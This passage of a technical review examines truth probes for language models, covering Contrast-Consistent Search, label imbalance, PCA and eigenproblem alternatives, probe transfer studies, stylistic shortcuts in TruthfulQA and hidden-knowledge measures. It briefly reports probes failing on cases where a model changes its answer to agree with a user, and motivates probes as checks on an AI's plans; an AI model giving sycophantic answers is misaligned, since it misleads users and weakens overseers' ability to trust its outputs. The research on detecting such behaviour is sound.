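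CCS also transferred well between tasks. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. But Burns and colleagues computed new averages, m_yes and m_no, for every dataset they tested. The result is therefore good evidence that w transfers, but it doesn't show whether the averages from one dataset would work on another.

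### Subtracting the averages brings a cutoff back

Moving the averages to one side of the decision rule gives

w·(x_yes − x_no) > w·(m_yes − m_no).

The left side is the difference between the two raw scores for this question, and the right side is the average difference over the whole dataset. The constant b has cancelled, but the average difference now acts as a cutoff that is the same for every question.

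Suppose the word "yes" adds a to the difference, and the true completion scores d higher than the false one. The difference is then a + d when the correct answer is "yes" and a − d when it is "no". If a share q of the correct answers are "yes", the average difference is

a + (2q − 1)d.

When q = ½, this equals a, the word's effect, which CCS is meant to remove. When q = 0.9, it equals a + 0.8d, so CCS also removes most of the signal from questions whose answer is "yes".

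Suppose for now that a = 0 and that nine of ten questions have the answer "yes". The probe's raw differences are 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 for those nine, and −5 for the tenth. Every difference has the right sign, so the raw comparison gets all ten right. Subtracting the average difference, 4, makes the three smallest positive differences negative. Accuracy falls to 70%, below the 90% from answering "yes" every time.

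The raw comparison does not work in general, because a is rarely zero. If the word "yes" adds 10 to every difference, all ten differences are positive and the raw comparison gives "yes" for every question. Subtracting 10 would give the right answer each time, but the average difference is 14. The 10 is the midpoint between the average difference for "yes" questions (15) and the average for "no" questions (5), but computing those two averages requires labels.

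The normal model from the previous section shows how the damage grows. It had a gap of 2 between partners, noise of 1 and a paired accuracy of 92%. If w stays the same and only the share of "yes" answers changes, the results are:

| Correct answers that are "yes" | Accuracy on "yes" questions | Accuracy on "no" questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 70% | 80% | 98% | 85% |
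| 80% | 71% | 99% | 77% |
| 90% | 61% | 99% | 65% |
| 100% | 50% | – | 50% |

Imbalance can also make w harder to find. After normalisation, the variance that truth contributes to the pair differences is 4q(1 − q)d². At 90% "yes", this is 36% of its value in balanced data, so another feature is more likely to dominate.

Angsten and Hays (2023), in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed the problem while trying to replicate the original results. They unbalanced some of the same datasets to varying degrees by removing questions with one of the two answers. Performance fell considerably at a 20/80 split on IMDB, a set of film reviews, but only at 10/90 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Some datasets were surprisingly robust.

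Both accuracy and AUROC fell on IMDB. Subtracting the same number from every pair difference doesn't change their order, so if the AUROC ranks questions by this difference, a misplaced cutoff can't explain the drop in AUROC. The fitting probably also found a worse direction.

Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether each of an AI system's plans would be catastrophic for humanity. The answer should almost always be "no", but the rare "yes" answers matter most. To balance such a dataset, someone would already need to know the answers.

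For questions with two listed options, shuffling their order solves the problem without labels, because "choice 1" is then correct about half the time. Burns and colleagues do this for their news topics. Yes/no questions would need a different method, such as negating half of them at random, but negation can change what a probe detects. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tests CCS on reversed statements for this reason.

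### How much the loss contributes

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method on the same pairs. They took the difference between the two normalised vectors for each question and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If half of the correct answers are "yes", truth shifts the differences one way for half of the questions and the opposite way for the rest, so it may well be the largest source of variation. PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS.

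Emmons argued in 2023 that contrast pairs and standard methods account for most of CCS's performance, and that the consistency loss may matter little. He estimated that the simpler methods are 97–98% as effective as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite this estimate and largely agree with him. In their experiments, CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would.

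The similarity has a mathematical explanation. Write s_yes and s_no for the two normalised scores. The quantity that PCA maximises is

Var(s_yes − s_no) = Var(s_yes) + Var(s_no) − 2Cov(s_yes, s_no).

The two variances are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when partners have opposite scores, which resembles consistency. PCA on the pair differences therefore optimizes something similar to both parts of the CCS loss.

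But PCA can fail where CCS succeeds. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested both on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. With activations from the final full stop, PCA scored 51% on statements about cities, 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on a set of comparisons. The median CCS probe scored 98%, 93% and 92%. In each case a later principal component did much better (the second scored 97% on cities), so the pair differences did contain information about truth, but truth was not their largest source of variation, as Emmons's conclusion requires.

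### Thirty random starts

Schouten and Bloem trained CCS from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets. On simple facts about cities and translations, accuracy averaged 99–100% and hardly varied. On RTE it averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points depending on the token. The table shows some of their results for activations from the answer token. SNLI, like RTE, asks about the relation between two sentences, and COPA asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The last column shows results for the method they propose to replace CCS.

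| Dataset | CCS, lowest | CCS, median | CCS, highest | PCA | Eigenproblem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Amazon | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| IMDB | 86% | 87% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| SNLI | 49% | 86% | 90% | 77% | 82% |
| COPA | 51% | 55% | 68% | 54% | 53% |
| RTE | 46% | 50% | 61% | 49% | 50% |

On SNLI, training with the same data and loss produced a probe at chance from one initialization and a probe with 90% accuracy from another. When results vary this much on a dataset, a single CCS run is weak evidence about what the model represents.

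They tested each loss alone on five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. This was unexpected because consistency was the method's central idea, and Burns and colleagues had added the confidence loss only to rule out the probe that gives 0.5 to every statement.

They then ruled out that probe in other ways, by fixing the length of w and excluding directions in which the training data did not vary. Consistency alone still reached only 58–77%, so the confidence loss must do more than rule out that probe. They found that it also pulls w towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. On IMDB, probes trained with confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

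### Relative consistency

Variation matters because tiny scores are automatically consistent. Suppose one direction gives the two completions of a question normalised scores of 0.01 and 0.01, and another gives them 3 and −2. With b = 0, the first direction's probabilities are 0.5025 and 0.5025, which add up to 1.005. The second direction's are about 0.95 and 0.12, which add up to 1.07. The consistency loss is about 200 times smaller for the first direction, even though it doesn't separate the completions at all.

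Schouten and Bloem argue that the sum of the two scores should be small relative to the scores themselves. One of their measures is

Σ(s_yes + s_no)² / Σ(s_yes² + s_no²),

with both sums taken over all pairs. It is 0 when partners always have exactly opposite scores and 2 when their scores are always equal. For the single pair above, the first direction gets 2 and the second gets 1/13, or about 0.08.

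The direction that minimises this ratio is the solution of an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra problem that can be solved directly, without random starts or a confidence loss. A closely related version uses the difference between the two sums instead of their ratio. It finds the unit-length direction that gives the most negative covariance between s_yes and s_no. This version, shown in the table, matched CCS wherever CCS was stable and fell between CCS's best and worst runs elsewhere. With activations from the full stop, it also scored 93–99% on the three datasets where PCA had failed.

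The normal model helps explain how the eigenproblem differs from PCA. For balanced questions with gap d, offset spread s and noise σ, PCA maximises the variance d² + 2σ², while the eigenproblem minimises the covariance s² − d²/4. Pair offsets don't affect PCA, but it can pick a direction because it is noisy. The eigenproblem's covariance is unaffected by independent noise but grows with offset spread, so the method may reject a direction that orders pairs well. Neither method directly optimises paired accuracy, which depends on d/σ.

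An eigenproblem also returns a series of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how consistent the direction is. On the Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was far larger than the others, as expected if the completions differed in only one important feature. On datasets where CCS was unreliable, several eigenvalues were similar in size.

On COPA, the top direction seemed to track sentiment rather than truth. In one item, a host serves dinner to his guests, and the two possible effects are that they were gracious or that they went hungry. Along the top direction, "hungry" scored 3.2 and "gracious" scored −2.3. Other items showed the same pattern, with unpleasant events at one end and pleasant ones at the other. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run, but identifying it as the better guide to truth required the labels.

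### Other features with opposite values

Farquhar and colleagues object that nothing in the CCS loss is specific to truth. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether the question contains the letter k. Suppose it outputs p_yes = 1 and p_no = 0 for questions with the property, and p_yes = 0 and p_no = 1 for the others. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. They also prove that, with the symmetric version of the loss, any CCS probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing its loss.

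The proofs show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and fitting may never find them. The result of fitting depends on the model, the prompts and the optimiser. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether fitting finds such probes in practice, mainly with the model Chinchilla-70B and 50 random starts for each method.

In one experiment, a random half of the film-review prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% for CCS, PCA and a clustering method. Instead, PCA and clustering separated the prompts well by their last word, and many CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

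Taking the difference between a review's two completions removes the direct effect of anything they share, including the added word at the end of both. It does not remove the word's interaction with the answer. The model can represent "positive" and "negative" differently when "Banana" follows than when "Shed" does, so the difference can still depend on the added word.

A more realistic version of the experiment inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not represent what Alice believes, since detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the answer would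 give the same result.

In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice was an anti-capitalist who always gave the wrong answer when a text was about a company, but did not include her answer to the test question. Almost half of the CCS probes matched the wrong answer she would give about companies, while doing well on other topics. PCA and clustering stayed accurate here.

Burns anticipated this kind of objection in 2022. He accepted that a model might have other truth-like features but expected them to be few enough to list, so that one could pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These beliefs would all be as consistent as the model's own.

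Schouten and Bloem see the lack of specificity partly as an advantage, because the method can find features other than truth. Their eigenvalues can also help detect when a dataset contains several consistent features, but they don't identify which one is truth, as the COPA case shows.

Labelled pairs would have shown that the Banana and Alice probes were not tracking truth, because the words and opinions were random and the probes' accuracy on the reviews was close to chance. Labelled pairs would help less if Alice were usually right, because a probe that followed her opinion would then have high paired accuracy. Only questions she got wrong could distinguish it from a truth probe.

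## Comparing about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13B-chat by relative scores

In *how well do truth probes generalise* (2024), an author posting as mishajw compared eight probing methods, including Contrast-Consistent Search. The aim was to test whether a direction learned from one kind of text, such as film reviews, also scores true statements above false ones in another, such as statements about cities. If a language model has a single internal notion of truth, a direction learned from any dataset should work on all of them.

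The model was Llama-2-13B-chat, which was released in 2023 and is now several generations old. mishajw trained each of the eight methods on each of 18 datasets at ten of the model's 40 layers, which makes 1,440 probes. mishajw trained each probe on 400 questions and tested it on up to 2,000 new questions from each of the 18 datasets, for about 25,000 evaluations in total.

| Method | How it finds the direction | Uses labels | Uses groups |
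|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-Consistent Search | Looks for opposite verdicts on opposite answers | No | Yes |
| Linear Artificial Tomography | Main component of differences between random pairs of texts | No | No |
| PCA | Main component of the activations | No | No |
| Grouped PCA | PCA after subtracting each question's average | No | Yes |
| Difference in means | Average true minus average false | Yes | No |
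| Linear discriminant analysis | Difference in means, adjusted by the inverse covariance matrix | Yes | No |
| Logistic regression | Best guess of the labels | Yes | No |
| Grouped logistic regression | The same after subtracting each question's average | Yes | Yes |

A method uses groups if it takes into account which answers belong to the same question. The "no labels" methods still needed labels to choose the sign of the direction.

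Eight of the datasets came from Burns and colleagues, five from Marks and Tegmark, and five from a paper on representation engineering, the practice of reading and changing a model's activations. The last five are multiple-choice exams and quizzes whose items end with the phrase about plausibility quoted earlier.

### One rule for methods with and without a cutoff

mishajw counted a probe as successful if it gave the correct answer a higher score than the incorrect one, which tests every method on its direction alone. Logistic regression also produces a cutoff, but PCA does not. To classify single texts, mishajw would have needed to choose a cutoff for PCA, and probably a new one for each test dataset because the formats differ so much. The comparison would then have partly measured how well those cutoffs were chosen.

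The rule is closely related to grouped training. If a question has a true answer with activations x₁ and a false one with activations x₂, subtracting their average leaves (x₁ − x₂)/2 and (x₂ − x₁)/2. Grouped logistic regression is therefore trained on the same differences that determine the test result, but it did about as well as ordinary logistic regression.

Grouping affected PCA much more. PCA finds the direction of largest variation in the data, which may come from topic or length, and subtracting each question's average removes whatever its answers share. The difference in means needs no grouped version because, with one true and one false answer per question, subtracting the average false answer from the average true answer gives the same result as averaging the differences within each question.

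### Where the scoring rule changed

Two datasets had no pairs. Their statements join two claims about cities, with "and" in one dataset and "or" in the other. For these datasets, mishajw reported the highest accuracy that any cutoff on the ROC curve gave.

With 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, choosing the cutoff with the test labels inflates accuracy only slightly. A useless direction would average about 51.4% at its best cutoff. Judging one statement is also harder than comparing two, which is a bigger obstacle to comparing the results. Under the normal model from earlier, a direction with 84% accuracy on the "and" statements could be as good as one that scores 92% on pairs.

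Some questions had more than two answers, such as those in dbpedia_14, a dataset that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. For such questions in the datasets from Burns and colleagues, mishajw kept the right answer and one wrong answer. This makes the task easier and, on dbpedia_14, raises chance accuracy from 7% to 50%. In the normal model, the probe with 92% paired accuracy would rank the right answer first among all 14 answers 62% of the time.

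The score also depends on which wrong answer is used. For an entry about a village, "company" is more obviously wrong than "natural place". A high score on one pair per question therefore doesn't show that the right answer would score higher than all the alternatives.

The post lists two to five answers per question for the five multiple-choice datasets, but doesn't specify whether the right answer had to score higher than one wrong answer or all of them. With five answers, chance is 50% if the right answer is compared with one wrong answer and 20% if it is compared with all four.

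### Recovered accuracy

Some datasets are harder than others, so mishajw compared each probe's accuracy on a dataset with what probes trained on that dataset could achieve. The calculation has three steps:

1. Train probes with every method and layer on the dataset's own training questions.
2. Choose the one with the highest accuracy on a separate validation set, and measure its accuracy on the test questions. This is the dataset's bar.
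3. Divide the accuracy of a probe from elsewhere by the bar, and count anything above 100% as 100%.

The result is the recovered accuracy. For example, a probe that orders 76% of pairs correctly on a dataset with a bar of 95% has a recovered accuracy of 76/95, or 80%.

The bar, which the post calls a "threshold", is an accuracy over a whole dataset and is unrelated to any cutoff on probe scores. The pairwise datasets have this bar even though they are scored without a cutoff.

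A commenter worried that a random probe would get 100% recovered accuracy, which would bias the measure towards ineffective probes. This would happen if each probe's accuracy on another dataset were divided by its own accuracy on its training dataset, since a random probe gets about 50% on both. mishajw replied that all probes tested on a dataset are compared with the best probe's accuracy, so a random probe would probably do poorly.

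The reply answers the objection as stated, but a random probe can still score too high. On pairs, its relative score is 50% divided by the bar, which is about 50% if the bar is 99% but 80% if the bar is 62.5%. Whether this affected the results depends on the bars, which mishajw checked and found sensible. The post reports only one of them, 99.3% for the "and" statements.

Subtracting chance accuracy (50%) from both numbers solves this problem. The probe with 76% accuracy and a bar of 95% then recovers (76 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 58%, of the possible improvement over guessing, and a random probe recovers none of it.

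### How well the directions transferred

Probes up to layer 9 did poorly. From layer 13 on, 36% of probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy. mishajw took this as evidence for a single general notion of truth in the model. Because recovery was incomplete, mishajw also suggested that other features may interfere with the truth direction, or that the model may represent truth in several highly correlated ways.

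The best probe used the difference in means on dbpedia_14 at layer 21, and recovered 92.8% on average. Changing its method, training data or layer one at a time made little difference. mishajw chose it by comparing probes two at a time on validation questions, leaving out any dataset on which either probe had trained, and picking the probe with the most wins. This prevents a probe from winning because its own dataset is hard for others. But the comparisons used the same 18 datasets as the average, so the probe might do worse on new ones.

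Methods that use labels did somewhat better than those that don't, except for linear discriminant analysis, which did much worse than the rest. It did better than the difference in means on the dataset it was trained on, but worse on other datasets. A commenter who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth* said he had found the same. This fits the earlier explanation that the covariance adjustment tilts w to suit features of one dataset that are unrelated to truth.

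The training data also mattered. The datasets formed three clusters that matched the three papers they came from, so the probes probably learned some things specific to a format. mishajw suggested that some probes had overfitted to the token where an answer becomes true or false, and the added plausibility phrase moves that token away from the end.

The "and" statements transferred far better than the other data from Marks and Tegmark, both as training data and as test data. This may be partly because mishajw combined plain and negated statements about cities, and did the same for translations, but left the "and" and "or" statements alone. The commenter guessed that this mixing had hurt transfer, but it can't explain why the "or" statements, which were also unmixed, transferred poorly.

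### TruthfulQA and likely falsehoods

A probe that detected only likely text could do well on many of these datasets. *TruthfulQA* (2021) separates likelihood from truth by asking questions that people often answer falsely. *TruthfulQA* found that larger models gave more of these false answers. One explanation it offered was that they are better at learning the patterns of their training text, including its errors. A scorer that tracked only likelihood should therefore often prefer the popular false answer.

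mishajw measured every probe on TruthfulQA and concluded that 94.6% of those that recovered more than 80% elsewhere were detecting something more than likelihood. Many of them still did worse than a prompt that asked the model for a calibrated judgement. In the comments, mishajw also doubted that TruthfulQA can separate truth from what humans think is true.

Another weakness is that a probe can beat likelihood without detecting truth if the right answers have a recognisable style.

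### Picking the right answer without the question

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the question. One rule eliminates any answer that implies another, since only one can be correct. For example, when the question is what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about, two of the options are smoking weed and smoking marijuana, which mean the same thing, so both can be ruled out. Another rule picks the odd one out, which here is the loss of innocence in children. A working version that used a language model to apply the rules reached 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for guessing.

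These rules require seeing several answers together. A linear probe can't use them because it scores each answer separately, and a person who sees only one right and one wrong answer can't use them either.

After reading a draft of Turner's criticism, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a version with two options per question, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They chose the wrong answers by hand to target the misconception and, where possible, kept them similar to the right ones in format and length. Nearly all the models they tested did better with two options than with the original list, which they took as a sign that models had not been using the extra options as clues. This evidence is weak, because guessing alone succeeds more than twice as often with two options.

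They also reported that more capable models now tend to score higher, and that this seems to hold even for base models, which are trained only to predict text. For newer models, the true answer may often also be the more likely one, which would make TruthfulQA a weaker test of whether a probe follows likelihood.

The two-option version still contains clues to the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on half the pairs to choose between the two answers without the question. It chose correctly in 83% of the other pairs. Style alone may not account for this accuracy, because a language model can also recognise many true answers from facts learned in pretraining.

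Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, removed that ambiguity by using six features that contain no such knowledge: whether an answer begins with a negation, how many negations it has, how much it hedges, how many words it has, their average length and how often words repeat. On the 790 pairs in the two-option version, a logistic regression on these features classified 68.9% of single answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715.

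Negation was by far the most useful clue. According to the *Judging by the Cover* project page, 25% of true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. This is natural in a dataset about misconceptions, where the truth is often that nothing happens. But a probe that simply scored answers with negation higher would beat both chance and likelihood.

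Matching cancels only what the two answers share, so it does not remove this kind of clue. If the true and false answers differ in wording in the same way in most pairs, a probe can have high paired accuracy even if it does not respond to truth.

### What happened when the clues were reversed

To test whether probes rely on such clues, Namjoo and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the activations of nine language and text-encoding models on TruthfulQA answers. They tested these probes on 131 new pairs about misconceptions, in which the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length, and the true ones were short positive claims. Another 131 pairs covered neutral factual questions, and their style was not controlled.

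They also trained each probe on a cleaned version of TruthfulQA. An algorithm repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the six clues, then put back any pair it could without raising the clues' AUROC above 0.53. This left 476 pairs. The table shows paired accuracy for six of the models and for the six features alone.

| Scores based on | Reversed clues, full training set | Reversed clues, cleaned training set | Neutral questions, full training set |
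|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27% | 45% | 63% |
| BGE-large | 34% | 46% | 65% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 43% | 63% | 64% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 58% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 63% | 66% |
| ModernBERT-base | 62% | 73% | 53% |
| Six features alone | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Random guessing on 131 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard error of just over 4 points, so 27% is far too low to be due to chance. The Llama probe mostly followed the clues when they were misleading. Cleaning the training data significantly improved five of the nine probes on the reversed pairs but made no significant difference to any of them on neutral questions.

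These probes were weak even on neutral questions, where none exceeded 68%, and the models were small. A better probe on a larger model might rely less on style. But the experiment shows that a probe trained on TruthfulQA can learn the wrong feature, and that a test with the same clues would not reveal this.

### A baseline that sees only the wording

The natural control is a simple classifier trained on the words alone, using the same training questions as the probe, and scored on the same test pairs with the same measure. The measure must match because 68.9% of single answers classified correctly is not directly comparable with a paired accuracy. Only the part of the probe's score above the control's score is evidence that the activations add information beyond the wording.

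In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated such baselines for the datasets of Marks and Tegmark from short sequences of letters and words. The baseline was 46%, about chance, for plain city statements. It was 99% for statements that one number is larger than another, although both statements in each pair contain the same words. The classifier can tell true statements from false ones by word order. If most training statements that begin with "ninety" are true, it can learn this without knowing how large ninety is.

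High probe accuracy on number comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects truth if it trained on the same kind of statement. mishajw's version mixed "larger than" with "smaller than" statements. The number order that makes one kind true makes the other false, so mixing them should remove this clue for a classifier that only adds up evidence from separate word sequences.

Testing on a different dataset is more informative, because the wording clues often don't carry over. Garg's baseline trained on number comparisons got 49% on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes for Llama-2-13B reached 97%. This supports mishajw's decision to judge probes by how well they transfer.

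Transfer can also reverse a clue, so that wording that marked true statements in training marks false ones in testing. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the wording baseline scored 0% and the Llama-2-13B probe scored 7%, so the probe mostly followed word order. The Llama-2-70B probe scored 55%.

To put such results on one scale, Garg uses

(probe score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline),

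where the ceiling is the best score that the full text allows. This is the chance correction from before with the wording baseline in place of chance. With a ceiling of 100%, the translation result is (97 − 49)/(100 − 49), or 94%. For mishajw's study, one could use each dataset's bar as the ceiling and a wording baseline trained on the same source data as the probe.

A baseline near chance shows only that the features it uses are weak predictors of the label. Chandak and colleagues tested GoldenSwag, a version of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag that other researchers had cleaned to reduce shortcuts. Their answer-only classifier reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

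### Later findings on transfer

Later studies found more failures than mishajw's averages might suggest. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred poorly between many tasks and that most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from school science questions, biology exams and TruthfulQA in five models, and found no two with a similarity above 0.31.

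Two directions with low cosine similarity can still rank texts the same way. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but they rank a dataset's texts identically if the activations differ only in their first number. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) therefore weighted each dimension by how much the test data varied along it. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

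Ying and colleagues found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. Each true–false pair in that test shared a question and a user biography, so offsets may have lowered the AUROC, but they are unlikely to explain the whole failure. Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.55 would correspond to a paired accuracy of only 61% even with a correlation of 0.8 between partners' scores.

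mishajw had ended by asking whether training on several datasets would help. In the experiments of Ying and colleagues, a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, including the lies told to please a user. Poor transfer from one dataset is therefore compatible with a general truth direction that the dataset was too narrow to identify. The probe still needed examples of every kind of text on which it succeeded, so this doesn't show that it would work on a new kind.

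Layer and training stage also affect how well probes work. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes were nearly perfect on simple facts from layer 4 onward, but transferred to a close variant of the same statements only from the middle layers. Ying and colleagues found that factual probes were better in base models than in chat models at detecting answers changed to please a user. For the 70B Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. All of mishajw's probes came from a chat model.

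## Hidden knowledge: ranking every right answer against every wrong one

For many datasets, mishajw kept only one wrong answer per question, so a probe could succeed by beating an easy alternative. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues instead compared every right answer they had for a question with every wrong one. They were testing whether language models contain more facts than their outputs show, which they call hidden knowledge, so they needed a measure that treats a probe and the model's output probabilities in the same way.

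### K and K*

For a single question, their measure is

K = (number of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (number of right–wrong pairs).

A question with two right answers and four wrong ones has eight pairs. When each question has one right answer and one wrong one, the average of K over many questions is the paired accuracy, except that a tie counts as a loss in K. The full definition of K also averages over different phrasings of the question, but the experiments used one phrasing.

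K* is 1 if K is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. Its average over questions is the share of questions for which a score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Random scores have an average K of 50%, but they rarely reach K* = 1. With one right answer and 200 wrong ones, they would reach it on one question in 201, on average.

Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its activations has a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin. One good probe is enough to provide the activation score. But the definition covers every possible output score, and they tested three, so a better one could still shrink the margin.

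They also find K more intuitive than AUROC because it comes from direct comparisons rather than an average over cutoffs. For the answers to a single question, the two give the same number unless there are ties. The more important difference is that researchers usually compute AUROC over a whole dataset, while K compares only answers to the same question.

### Who makes the Volvo B58?

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how four scores based on Gemma-2-9B rated six answers. P(True) is the model's probability of "correct" when it is shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

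| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Same, adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
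| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe scores both right answers higher than any wrong one, so K is 8/8. A cutoff of 0.5 would still reject all six answers, even the right ones. A cutoff between 0.065 and 0.080 would classify all six correctly, but finding it would require labels.

P(True) scores "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and it scores "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. Counting the tie as half would make K 5.5/8. At a cutoff of 0.5, P(True) accepts both right answers but also "BMW" and "BMW Group", so it classifies four of the six answers correctly. The probe also classifies four correctly at that cutoff, even though it ranks the answers much better.

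All four scores put "Volvo" above "BMW engines", so a test with only those two answers would not have shown any difference between the scores.

### Putting probes and output probabilities on one scale

The four scores for the answer "Volvo" (0.012, 0.110, 0.926 and 0.080) measure different things. The probability of generating an answer is shared among all possible answers, including different wordings of the right one, so "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" could never both exceed 0.5. P(True) can be high for several answers at once, and here it is above 0.9 for four of the six.

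A common cutoff would therefore make little sense, and separate cutoffs would raise the same problem as in mishajw's study. K depends only on the order of the answers, so we can use it to compare a probe with an output probability even if neither is calibrated.

Ranking does not remove the effect of answer length. The probability of generating an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. Two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.25, and five give about 0.03. The length-adjusted version takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.5 in both cases. This adjustment can change the order of the answers. In the Volvo example, it moves "BMW Group" above "Volvo".

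Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had earlier compared probes with output probabilities in *Cognitive Dissonance*, using two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets. On SciQ, a set of science questions for which they kept one right and one wrong answer, a probe on GPT-J was 88.6% accurate, compared with 84.1% for the output probabilities. The difference was about one point or less on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but more than 20 points for GPT-J on CREAK, a set of true and false claims.

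Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. Except on CREAK, they found few cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model's output was confidently wrong. K depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. In their experiments, a weighted average of the two methods reached 90.5% on SciQ with GPT-J, so the output contained some information that the probe had missed.

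### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions. Each question asked whom a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which record label represents a musician. They chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess. A question about a spouse has billions of possible answers, while a question about a capital city has only about 200.

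Each model answered every question once by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and 1,000 times by random sampling. In 64% of cases, the samples did not include the dataset's own answer, so the researchers added it. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, then judged each answer by comparing it with the dataset's. The researchers discarded about 8% of the questions because every sampled answer was right, which left no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare.

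The probe had a higher average K than all three output scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and topic. P(True) was always the best output score, and the probe's K was on average 40% higher than P(True)'s. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These differences are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%, but an equal rise from 0.70 would count as 29%.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated the right answer in 1,000 attempts. Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" either, though it did generate "Volvo". Chance would rarely produce such a ranking when there are many wrong answers.

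The practical benefit was much smaller. The researchers let each method pick one of the sampled answers, with these average accuracies across the three models:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random from the samples | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Highest probability of being generated | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, dataset's answer always included | 32.0% |
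| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 points, a relative gain of 12%. The table has no result for P(True), the strongest output score, so we can't tell whether the probe would also beat it at this task.

The size of the gap in K did not predict this benefit well. Gemma had the largest gap, but its accuracy rose only from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama had the smallest, and its accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.4%. One reason may be that K averages over all pairs, whereas the chosen answer depends only on which answer ranks first. A right answer that ranks above 199 of 200 wrong ones has a K of 99.5%, but the one wrong answer ranked above it is chosen instead.

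### How much was only a misplaced cutoff

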